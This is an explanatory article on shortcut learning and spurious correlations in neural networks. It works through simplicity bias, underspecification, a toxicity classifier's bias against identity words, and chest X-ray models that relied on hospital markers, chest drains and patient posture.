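Exceptions to the shortcut affect how strongly training pulls the network towards learning shape. Suppose a network has so far learned only the backgrounds of the 1,000 bird photos and, for simplicity, that shape always identifies the bird correctly. At the start, the photos' combined pull towards learning shape is 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. If every background matched its bird, the network's confidence could keep growing, and the pull would fall to about 7 at $m = 5$.

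With 50 mismatched photos, confidence settles at about $m = 2.9$, because the exceptions counteract further increases. The 950 matching photos then contribute 47.5 in total to the pull towards shape, and the 50 exceptions contribute the same amount, leaving about a fifth of the original pull. A large network can fit those 50 by memorizing them, without learning what waterbirds look like in general. This would account for the perfect training score and poor worst-group accuracy of Sagawa and colleagues' network.

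### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions before, or instead of, complex ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues found extreme cases in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). Each image in one of their data sets pairs a handwritten digit with a vehicle. The first class shows a 0 next to a car, and the second shows a 1 next to a truck. Either half is enough to identify the class, so a network could use both. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that every network Shah and colleagues trained relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not change the networks' answers. Larger networks and ensembles of several networks had the same problem.

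Shah and colleagues also tested networks on artificial features, measuring each feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes using that feature. Performance fell to chance when they scrambled the simplest feature but stayed perfect when they scrambled all the complex ones.

Gradient starvation is a plausible explanation, because the training data contains no exceptions to the digits' pattern for the networks to learn from. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that networks do learn to use the vehicles when they are trained in a different way.

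Simplicity bias also depends on how much data the network has. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A rule $p$ has a fixed cost $L(p)$, the bits needed to describe the rule itself, and a cost for every label it predicts imperfectly. With $N$ examples and an average excess cost of $D(p)$ bits per label, the total is

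$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per label, while a shape rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1 bits per label. The colour rule has the lower total below 4,500 examples, and the shape rule has the lower total above that. In this theory, a "simple" rule is one that the network can learn from few examples, which is close to what Hermann and colleagues mean by availability.

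Marty and colleagues tested the theory with handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as below or above 5, and the digit's colour was an unreliable cue. The network relied on colour when trained on few examples and switched to shape when trained on more. A second set of experiments added small watermarks, which were highly predictive but took a lot of memorizing. The network then used shape at medium amounts of data and switched to the watermarks at larger amounts, even though they would fail in a new context. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

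Collecting more data can therefore stop a network from relying on one shortcut but make another worth learning. The actual switches were more gradual than the theory predicts, though, and Marty and colleagues expect less tidy results in ordinary data, where many features are each partly reliable.

### Why the preference survives training

Lim and colleagues asked what remains of the preference once training has finished. They analyzed a linear network trained with squared error on data that form clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The clusters that fit the shortcut contain most of the examples. If the clusters' centres are at right angles to each other, the final weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has the size

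$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\lVert\mu_k\rVert$ is the distance of its centre from zero, and $\sigma^2$ is the average scatter of examples around their centres.

The table applies the formulas to clusters with the same shares as the groups of bird photos (47.5% and 2.5%), at a distance of 1 from zero. The learning speed is $\lambda$ in the equation for the remaining error.

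| Scatter $\sigma^2$ | Cluster | Learning speed $\lambda$ | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Large | 0.476 | 0.998 |
| 0.001 | Small | 0.026 | 0.962 |
| 0.5 | Large | 0.975 | 0.487 |
| 0.5 | Small | 0.525 | 0.048 |

When the clusters are tight, the network learns the large one 18 times as fast but eventually gives both nearly the same weight. When they are spread out, the speeds differ by less than a factor of two, but the large cluster's final weight is ten times the small one's. This happens because scatter acts as noise. Putting weight on a cluster's direction adds noise to the output for every example but benefits only that cluster's members. For a small cluster, the benefit is rarely worth the noise. Real photos of the same kind vary a lot, so Lim and colleagues think the spread-out case is more realistic.

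These linear networks rely on the shortcut, although Hermann and colleagues found linear networks relatively unbiased. The results are compatible because Hermann and colleagues counted only reliance beyond that of an optimal classifier, and the weights that Lim and colleagues calculated are already the best a linear rule can do on the skewed data.

Other researchers had attributed reliance on shortcuts to a preference for wide margins. Cross-entropy keeps rewarding higher confidence even after every training example is on the right side of the boundary. This favours rules that leave a wide gap between the classes, which a strong shortcut easily provides. Lim and colleagues studied training that also penalizes large outputs, which removes the reward for ever wider margins. As the penalty grows, the relative weights approach those that squared error produces. The shortcut keeps its influence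 because squared error also favours the large clusters. Wide margins can still contribute, since the penalty moved the boundary of a small network trained with cross-entropy.

Lim and colleagues also studied an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They used the network's predictions to infer which labels it had in effect learned, and found that its kernel favoured those labels over the true ones. This is some evidence that the theory extends beyond linear networks, but it would be stronger if they had identified the shortcuts without using the predictions.

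### Is the bias in the data or in the algorithm?

In June 2020 a program called PULSE, which generates sharp images of faces from blurry photos, produced a White man's face from a pixelated photo of Barack Obama. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, documented the argument that followed on Twitter. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". Timnit Gebru, then a leader of Google's work on AI ethics, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

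PULSE depended on a network trained on mostly White faces from Flickr. LeCun's best argument was that if engineers trained exactly the same system on pictures from Senegal, everyone would look African. Older systems used features that people designed by hand, which could introduce the designers' biases. Modern networks learn their features from raw pixels, and LeCun argued that choosing one general-purpose architecture over another doesn't make a system favour certain kinds of people. When challenged, he listed five causes of bias (the data, the features, the architecture, the objective and the way people deploy the system), but he considered data the main one in modern systems. His preferred remedy was to show the network each category equally often during training.

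According to *Representing the Underrepresented*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, part of Gebru's objection was that bias in AI arises from wider social disparities, which the field must also address. Experiments with digits and birds can't show whether she is right, because they begin after someone has chosen the task and the data.

Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, makes a narrower argument that experiments can test. Correcting the data requires knowing in advance which attributes will cause trouble, and having labels for them and their possible proxies. This is seldom possible with large collections of images or text. When the data remains imperfect, choices about the model still affect how much harm results, and they are often easier to change than the data.

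Hooker cites work in which a privacy technique that limits how much any one example can influence the weights, and adds random noise, reduced accuracy disproportionately for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African American English. Pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting weights, can have a similar effect. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) found that pruning barely changed overall accuracy but caused many errors on a small subset of examples, and was especially harmful for under-represented features. Hooker adds that stopping training early mostly hurts performance on examples with rare or difficult features. The kernel equation is consistent with this, since at $t = 5$ the network has removed more than 99% of the error along the fast direction but only 39% along the slow one.

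The experiments support LeCun on one point. A feature can't become a shortcut unless it correlates with the label in the training data, and Lim and colleagues' linear networks favour the shortcut simply because doing so gives the best linear fit to the skewed data. LeCun's explanation of why PULSE's faces came out White rather than Black is convincing.

But the same data can lead to very different amounts of bias. Hermann and colleagues found that changing only the network's depth, or only its type of unit, changed the bias. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network couldn't have learned the position rule in their pictures of stars and moons, because it applies the same small filters across the whole image. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that larger training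 steps made networks less reliant on spurious features across many data sets and architectures. They attribute this partly to the network making confident mistakes on the exceptions when the steps are large.

Balancing the data is not always enough. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), Bell and Sagun found that a network can perform worse on one group even when the groups are balanced and there is no obvious shortcut, because that group's examples are more complex for that network.

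It therefore makes little sense to attribute a fixed share of the bias to the data and the rest to the algorithm. Which training method works best can itself depend on the data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with Muon, an optimizer that learns different features at more even speeds, on handwritten digits with a spurious pixel added. Gradient descent favours the dominant feature, which was the digit when the pixel was faint and the pixel when it was bright. As a result, it did better than Muon with the faint pixel and worse with the bright one.

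## Correlations that hold in one context and fail in another

A different optimizer can make a network rely less on a shortcut, but some failures would occur even with perfect training. These happen when the best possible rule for the training context is a bad one in another context.

### A formal definition

Let $y$ be the label, $c$ a core feature, $s$ a spurious feature, and $e$ and $e'$ two contexts. Knowing the core feature gives the same probability for each label everywhere:

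$$P_e(y \mid c) = P_{e'}(y \mid c) \quad \text{for all } e, e'$$

For the spurious feature, the probability differs between at least some contexts:

$$P_e(y \mid s) \neq P_{e'}(y \mid s) \quad \text{for some } e, e'$$

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, call a set of features "invariant" if it satisfies the equation for core features. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) uses the same condition for core features and calls the rest spurious because their relation to the core features changes.

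A correlation can change just because the groups in the data change size. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) explains the correlation between birds and backgrounds this way.

The equation for core features also requires the labels to stay about equally common. Suppose shape correctly identifies 90% of waterbirds and 90% of landbirds. If half of all the birds are waterbirds, then 90% of the birds that look like waterbirds are waterbirds. If only a fifth are waterbirds, that figure drops to 69%, because landbirds make up more of the birds that look like waterbirds. This drop doesn't make shape a spurious feature, so the calculations below keep the two kinds of bird equally common.

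*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) classifies spurious correlations in text data by how they arise. The label may produce the feature, as when critics who like a film end their reviews with "Recommended". An unseen factor may affect both the label and the text. Or the selection of examples may create the correlation. If an editor prints only short letters of praise and long letters of complaint, length will correlate with opinion in the printed letters even though it doesn't across all the letters received.

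### The best rule for one context

In the set of 1,000 bird photos, the background matches the bird 95% of the time and the shape rule is right 90% of the time. The strength of each clue can be written as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that the clue is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.94 \qquad \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} = 2.20$$

If the two clues err independently, their log-odds add when they agree, giving 5.14, or 99.4% certainty. When they disagree, the log-odds subtract, leaving 0.75 in favour of the background, or 68% certainty. The best classifier for this context therefore always follows the background, because shape can lower its confidence but never reverse its answer.

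| Context | Backgrounds that match the bird | Best classifier for the training context | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Random backgrounds | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Reversed backgrounds | 5% | 5% | 90% |

The classifier's confidence also becomes misleading in the reversed context. When the background matches the shape it detects, its confidence is still 99.4%, but it is right only 32% of the time because the two usually match when it has misidentified the shape.

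The background is just as informative in the reversed context as in the original one, and a classifier that reversed its background rule would score 95% there. But the classifier has no information that the context has changed. Even a small risk of reversal can make the shape rule the better choice. The shape rule would be more accurate overall if more than about 5.6% of future photos came from the reversed context and the rest from the original one.

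More data from the training context would not reduce the error in a new context, because the classifier is already the best one for the training context. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows this with a simulation in which a spurious feature is positively related to the outcome in one context and negatively in another. The squared error in the new context was about 18 times the training error, and the ratio did not shrink as the training set grew.

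### Why one context cannot reveal the core feature

Looking harder at the training data doesn't solve the problem either. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with two features, which can be thought of as the shape and colour of a digit. In the data as a whole, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour matches it 85% of the time. The data are an equal mixture of two contexts, but nobody recorded which example came from which. Two quite different explanations fit:

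| Explanation | Context | Shape matches label | Colour matches label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is core | A | 75% | 80% |
| Shape is core | B | 75% | 90% |
| Colour is core | A | 80% | 85% |
| Colour is core | B | 70% | 85% |

Both processes produce exactly the same mixture, down to the frequency of every combination of shape, colour and label, so no algorithm can tell from the mixture alone which process produced it. Lin and colleagues prove that for any data of this kind, some other process would generate the same data with different core features.

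They then built both versions with images of handwritten digits and tested networks in a new context where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. When shape was the core feature, ordinary training scored 86.4% on the training data and 14.5% in the new context. When colour was core, it scored 86.3% and 80.1%, because the network had again relied on colour. A method that infers contexts from a biased network's behaviour had the opposite pattern, scoring 67.2% in the new context when shape was core and 17.8% when colour was. Only invariant risk minimization, a training method that was given the true contexts, did reasonably well in both versions (66.4% and 84.7%).

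Identifying the core feature therefore requires something from outside the data, such as a record of where each example came from or an assumption about which features are likely to be stable. A person can tell that shape is the core feature of the digits only because they know what people normally use digits for.

Animal experiments have the same problem. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that navigated a maze by smelling the paint on its walls, although they seemed to be telling colours apart. The rats lost this ability once the researchers controlled for smell.

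### Animals in unfamiliar places

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which stay in one place and take pictures automatically. These cameras suit the study of context because each one's background hardly changes and no photographer chooses the angle. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona used 57,868 images from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. They tested a network on new pictures from the cameras used in training and on pictures from other cameras. Both sets of test pictures came from the same region and showed the same species, in a similar mix.

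The network misclassified 19.06% of the pictures from familiar sites and 41.04% of those from new ones. With the pictures cropped to the animal, the error rates were 8.14% and 19.56%.

Cropping removed more than half of the errors at both kinds of site, but the error rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. The wider scenery can't be the only cause of that gap. A crop still includes some background, and sites can differ in lighting, in vegetation that hides part of the animal, and in how close animals come to the lens. Chest X-ray models can fail at new hospitals for similar reasons.

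The 2018 work also popularized the example of image recognizers missing a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues mention the opposite mistake, in which a network labelled a green hillside without animals as a herd of grazing sheep.

Accuracy drops further when a model is used in another region. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) report in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* that it sometimes falls "catastrophically", because the new region has unfamiliar species as well as unfamiliar backgrounds. They recommend finding the animals with a general detector and then training a classifier on a small set of local labels. Researchers are still studying the problem, and *WildIng* (2026) uses the 2018 pictures and a collection from the Serengeti to test models across continents.

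### Words that signalled abuse

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google unit, studied a network that scores comments for toxicity. The training data were 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Early versions of the network gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

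The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments were toxic, judging by the test set, which came from the same source. Bayes' rule then gives the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic:

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{"gay"}) = \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$$

The word therefore raised the probability of toxicity from about 10% to 58%, and a model trained to reduce its average error is likely to use such a strong clue. But the 58% applies to arguments between Wikipedia editors, and nearly every use of the word in a newspaper's events listing is harmless. Jigsaw's slides for Data Council, a data engineering conference, show a naively trained model giving "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82 out of 1 and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" a score of 0.46.

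Other words had similar but mostly weaker associations. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, and "homosexual" was four times as common. "Heterosexual" was slightly less common in toxic comments than overall.

The network could have used the rest of the sentence to separate insults from neutral mentions. Dixon and colleagues think it had too few examples to make this necessary. Their percentages imply that only about 640 comments contained "gay", and roughly 270 of those were harmless.

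To test this explanation, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to supply harmless uses of the affected words, and retrained the network. They made 77,000 test sentences by filling simple templates with different identity words, and measured how much the rate of false alarms varied from word to word. The variation fell by 29%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages did not reduce it, so the kind of text mattered, not just the amount. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. Most of the variation remained, perhaps because encyclopedia prose doesn't resemble the way people mention their identity in a discussion.

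### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

Large language models can pick up less obvious correlations. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked whether models associate a sentence's grammatical pattern, meaning its sequence of parts of speech, with its subject area. "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" share the pattern adverb, verb, name, verb, and a model they tested also answered "France" to the nonsensical one.

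In a controlled test, researchers took pairs from Wikipedia-based data, such as a place and its country or a book and its author. They wrote each kind of fact in its own sentence pattern, with neutral wording such as "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". They trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on 21,606 of these examples. Then they asked the models for the same facts, using either the original pattern or one from another subject area, and also varied the words.

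| Wording of the prompt | Accuracy, original pattern | Accuracy, pattern from another area |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.92–0.94 | 0.40–0.51 |
| Synonyms | 0.91–0.93 | 0.40–0.43 |
| Words of opposite meaning | 0.90–0.93 | 0.41–0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.13–0.24 | 0.24–0.27 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.53–0.84 | 0.44–0.63 |

Accuracy fell from above 0.9 to between 0.4 and 0.5 when the pattern came from another area. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, did no better than the smallest. Reversing the meaning of the words while keeping the pattern made almost no difference to accuracy. Substituting random words did affect it, so the "Quickly sit" example is not typical of the models in this test.

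The experiment was designed to encourage the models to use the shortcut. Every subject area had exactly one pattern, and the neutral wording gave the models few other hints about which kind of fact to supply. The neutral wording also makes the drop harder to interpret, because a careful human reader might not answer "France" either if told only that Paris "shares an established relationship" with something.

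Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in models trained by others, using prompts from a public instruction collection. One task was judging whether tweets were positive or negative. With synonyms in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 0.85 on patterns classed as familiar and 0.48 on the others, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 on both.

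This evidence is weaker because the researchers classed a pattern as familiar if the model had answered the original prompt correctly, and any model sensitive to wording will tend to do better on variations of prompts it has already got right. They also call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative because they could not check whether those models had trained on the collection. They did not test reasoning models.

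### Underspecification

Ordinary training on the bird photos favours the background because it is the better clue in those photos. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought cancerous. The marks may have reflected information that was not in the picture, in which case the most accurate classifier for those photos had to use them. That classifier would fail on patients no doctor had examined.

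Often several rules do equally well in the training context. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same test score. The stars and moons are an example, since shape, position and pixel count all gave the right answers.

They illustrate the idea with a standard model of epidemics, in which $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person infects others and $D$ is how long the infection lasts. Early in an epidemic, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people $I$ follows

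$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

so early case counts reveal only the difference $\beta - 1/D$. With $\beta = 0.3$ per day and $D = 10$ days, infections grow by about 20% a day. With $\beta = 0.6$ and $D = 2.5$ they grow at exactly the same rate. But according to the full model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in one case and about 6% in the other. If a program fits the early data by gradient descent, its forecast depends on the values it happened to start from.

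Neural networks have many adjustable weights, which start at random values. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image network, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on the altered ones.

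Language models vary even more. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

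Social bias can also differ between versions of the same model. D'Amour and colleagues trained another 100 versions of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, and measured whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". They repeated this for many professions and compared the results with the share of women in each job in the United States. The correlation was about 0.3 for some versions and 0.7 for others, although all were about equally good at rating similarity.

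These differences are hard to explain as structural failures. If the training data forced a model to use a shortcut, identically trained copies should all use it to about the same extent. The findings mean that a model may be less biased without being less accurate, but developers can't find such a model by choosing the copy with the highest score. D'Amour and colleagues tested 1,000 genetic models for predicting eye pressure and found that performance on British people was only weakly related to performance on others, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

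### When context is useful evidence

Models sometimes need an object's surroundings to identify it. An animal half hidden by leaves, for example, may be impossible to identify without its habitat. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) object to the habit of dismissing associations between objects and their surroundings as spurious. They compared networks' accuracy on whole images with their accuracy on crops that an automatic detector had made around the object.

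| Test images | Network | Whole image | Object only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ordinary web photos) | SigLIP 2 | 82.1% | 77.2% |
| Hard ImageNet (objects strongly tied to their surroundings) | SigLIP 2 | 74.4% | 57.3% |
| FungiTastic (fungi) | ConvNeXt | 47.6% | 45.0% |
| ImageNet-A (unusual, misleading photos) | ConvNeXt | 10.4% | 30.0% |
| Spawrious (dogs whose backgrounds change at test time) | ConvNeXt | 37.9% | 94.3% |

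The backgrounds help in the first three rows and hurt in the last two. For the fungi and dogs, the researchers trained a separate network on the crops. Backgrounds help identify fungi because many species grow only in certain surroundings. The 17-point loss on Hard ImageNet probably overstates the value of context, because the detector sometimes cropped the wrong object. Results improved when the researchers specified which object to detect.

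Zuo and Wang give a mathematical reason why features that don't cause the outcome can be worth using. Suppose an outcome $Y$ has two causes, $C_1$ and $C_2$, but nobody has measured $C_1$. A third quantity $X$ doesn't influence $Y$ but does depend on both causes:

$$Y = C_1 + C_2 + u \qquad X = C_1 - C_2 + v$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are random noise, and $C_1$, $C_2$, $u$ and $v$ are independent, each with a variance of 1. In medicine, $X$ might be a laboratory test that stands in for a state of the body doctors can't observe directly.

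Predicting $Y$ from $C_2$ alone gives an average squared error of 2. Using $X$ as well lowers it to 1.5, because $X$ carries information about the missing cause. What happens in a new context depends on what has changed. If a laboratory switches to a less reliable test, which adds noise with standard deviation $\delta$ to $X$, the error of the two-feature rule becomes

$$1.5 + \frac{\delta^2}{4}$$

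and the rule is worse than using $C_2$ alone once $\delta$ exceeds about 1.4. If instead the average of $C_1$ rises by 2, the error is 6 with $C_2$ alone but only 2.5 with both. So in that context, leaving out the feature that isn't a cause makes the prediction much worse.

The example also shows a weakness in the formal definition, because $C_2$ is a cause of $Y$ but its relation to $Y$ changes whenever the unmeasured cause shifts. In practice some causes nearly always go unmeasured, and Zuo and Wang cite several studies in which models restricted to causal features did no better than models that used all features. They also cite the counterargument that many benchmarks favour ordinary training because the useful spurious correlations still hold in their new contexts. Both points can be true, since neither approach is better under every kind of change.

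Zuo and Wang propose deciding separately for each context whether to use $X$. For example, a noisier laboratory test makes $X$ vary more, which is visible before anyone knows the outcomes. Their method learns from such signs when to use $X$. It did better than any fixed choice of features in simulations and two applications, though the gain was small when it predicted incomes from census data. It can't work if a harmful change and a harmless one look the same in the inputs.

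### Spurious for what purpose?

Whether a correlation is worth using also depends on the model's task. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, discuss an ImageNet photo of a person holding up a fish, labelled only "tench", the species of the fish. The person is irrelevant if the model has to name the species, but leaving the person out would be a serious error if it has to write a caption.

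Bell and Wang point out that if a correlation is spurious whenever it fails in some conceivable context, then all correlations are spurious, because one can always imagine a context in which a given correlation fails. Even shape fails as a clue to a bird's species if the photos include decoys. Somebody therefore has to decide which contexts count. The choice need not be arbitrary, since a developer who plans to sell a wildlife classifier in Kenya can find out what Kenyan backgrounds look like.

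Another standard is to ask which features a person would use. Geirhos and colleagues accept that people usually have clear expectations about the intended solution, but note that in medicine the aim may be to do better than people. A reliable sign of disease that no doctor had noticed would fail this standard but still be useful to patients. Bell and Wang add that people don't all see alike, since some findings about visual perception differ substantially between societies.

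The hardest cases are stable correlations that still do harm. Bell and Wang include the link between toxicity and mentions of minorities among these, because people direct a great deal of online abuse at minorities. Suppose the 58% figure for "gay" held on every website. A filter that deleted all comments containing the word would then be right more often than wrong, but it would also silence everyone who used the word innocently, many of them gay people talking about their own lives. Calling the correlation spurious would be misleading, since better data would only confirm it, and the objection is instead that the filter punishes people for abuse that others wrote.

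## Medical models that fail in a new hospital

Each hospital has its own scanners, patients and routines, so researchers can measure how a model's performance changes with the setting by testing it on records from different hospitals. Most report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

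### Pneumonia detectors that recognized the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two US institutions, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They held out X-rays from a third, Indiana University's hospital network, for external testing. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai but on only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's patients were too ill to go to the radiology department, and its X-rays were labeled as pneumonia even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

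The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training hospitals together and 0.815 in Indiana. But on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone it was 0.805, and on the NIH's alone it was 0.733. The combined score is higher than both because it includes comparisons between patients from different hospitals, which a network can often get right by recognizing the hospital. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the two hospitals' pneumonia cases but only 20.1% of their other X-rays. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would therefore score

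$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + 0.915 - 0.201}{2} \approx 0.857$$

without using the lungs at all. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images.

They also trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. It used the metal markers that technicians place in the picture to show left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

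The network's score of 0.815 in Indiana is slightly above its score within either training hospital, so the fall from 0.931 doesn't prove that it was worse at detecting pneumonia there. Zech and colleagues got better evidence from a controlled experiment. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of each set overall, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

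| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better on X-rays from the training hospitals and worse on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but they fall steadily as the training set becomes less balanced in either direction.

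Training a model for a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department on every test image. The two used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the type of machine was a clue to the diagnosis.

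### COVID-19 detectors that read markers and posture

Early in the pandemic, many teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks from the published methods. Their first data set, like those of the earlier teams, took its positive and negative images from different sources. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays from scientific papers and websites, and the negative ones were 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. Any difference between the sources therefore also separated positive images from negative ones. In the second data set, both positive and negative images came from the Valencia region of Spain.

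Networks trained on either data set had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same data set. DeGrave and colleagues report AUCs of 0.70 and 0.76 when the networks were tested on the other data set, so they lost about half of their advantage over guessing. Using sources from a single region did not prevent this drop.

To find the shortcuts, the researchers mapped which pixels influenced the networks most, then edited the images to check. In one test, they swapped the left–right markers of a positive and a negative image. The network's estimate that the healthy patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Only about 4 of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The estimate for the sick patient fell only from nearly 100% to 98.8%, so the network did not rely on the marker alone. It also used posture. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the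 top edge of the picture, where they usually appeared in the positive images, multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 700.

In an interview for the Physics World article *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. Researchers still use data sets that don't follow this principle. In 2026, *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* reported an audit of a pooled set of retinal photographs with seven classes. All the images of diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, were 1,024 pixels wide, and the other images came from collections that used a width of 512 pixels. A rule based on width alone gave the correct class for 11,221 of 11,223 images.

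### Collapsed-lung detectors that relied on the treatment

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a network trained on the NIH's X-rays to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. Drains were visible in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

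A pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. The overall score did not show this because most of the test patients had already been treated.

This shortcut differs from the earlier ones because doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains. Zech and colleagues warn that a model relying on such a feature may do well at new hospitals but have little clinical value. The change that matters here is from treated to untreated patients, and it can happen within one hospital, when a model trained on ward X-rays is used in the emergency department.

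The drains can also produce a performance gap between the sexes. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that pneumothorax detectors performed significantly differently for men and women in a large collection of X-rays from Stanford, where drains were not equally common in the two sexes. The difference was no longer significant on test sets with equal proportions of drains. Adding more X-rays of women to the training data might have done little to reduce a gap caused by drains.

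### Demographic shortcuts

Radiologists generally assume that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to do so. The networks predicted self-reported race with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from collections they had not trained on.

The obvious explanations account for little of this. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, a patient's diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and a model combining age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. In most cases, one ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole, and the networks still beat chance on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. Gichoya and colleagues could not identify the feature responsible, so developers can't simply crop it out.

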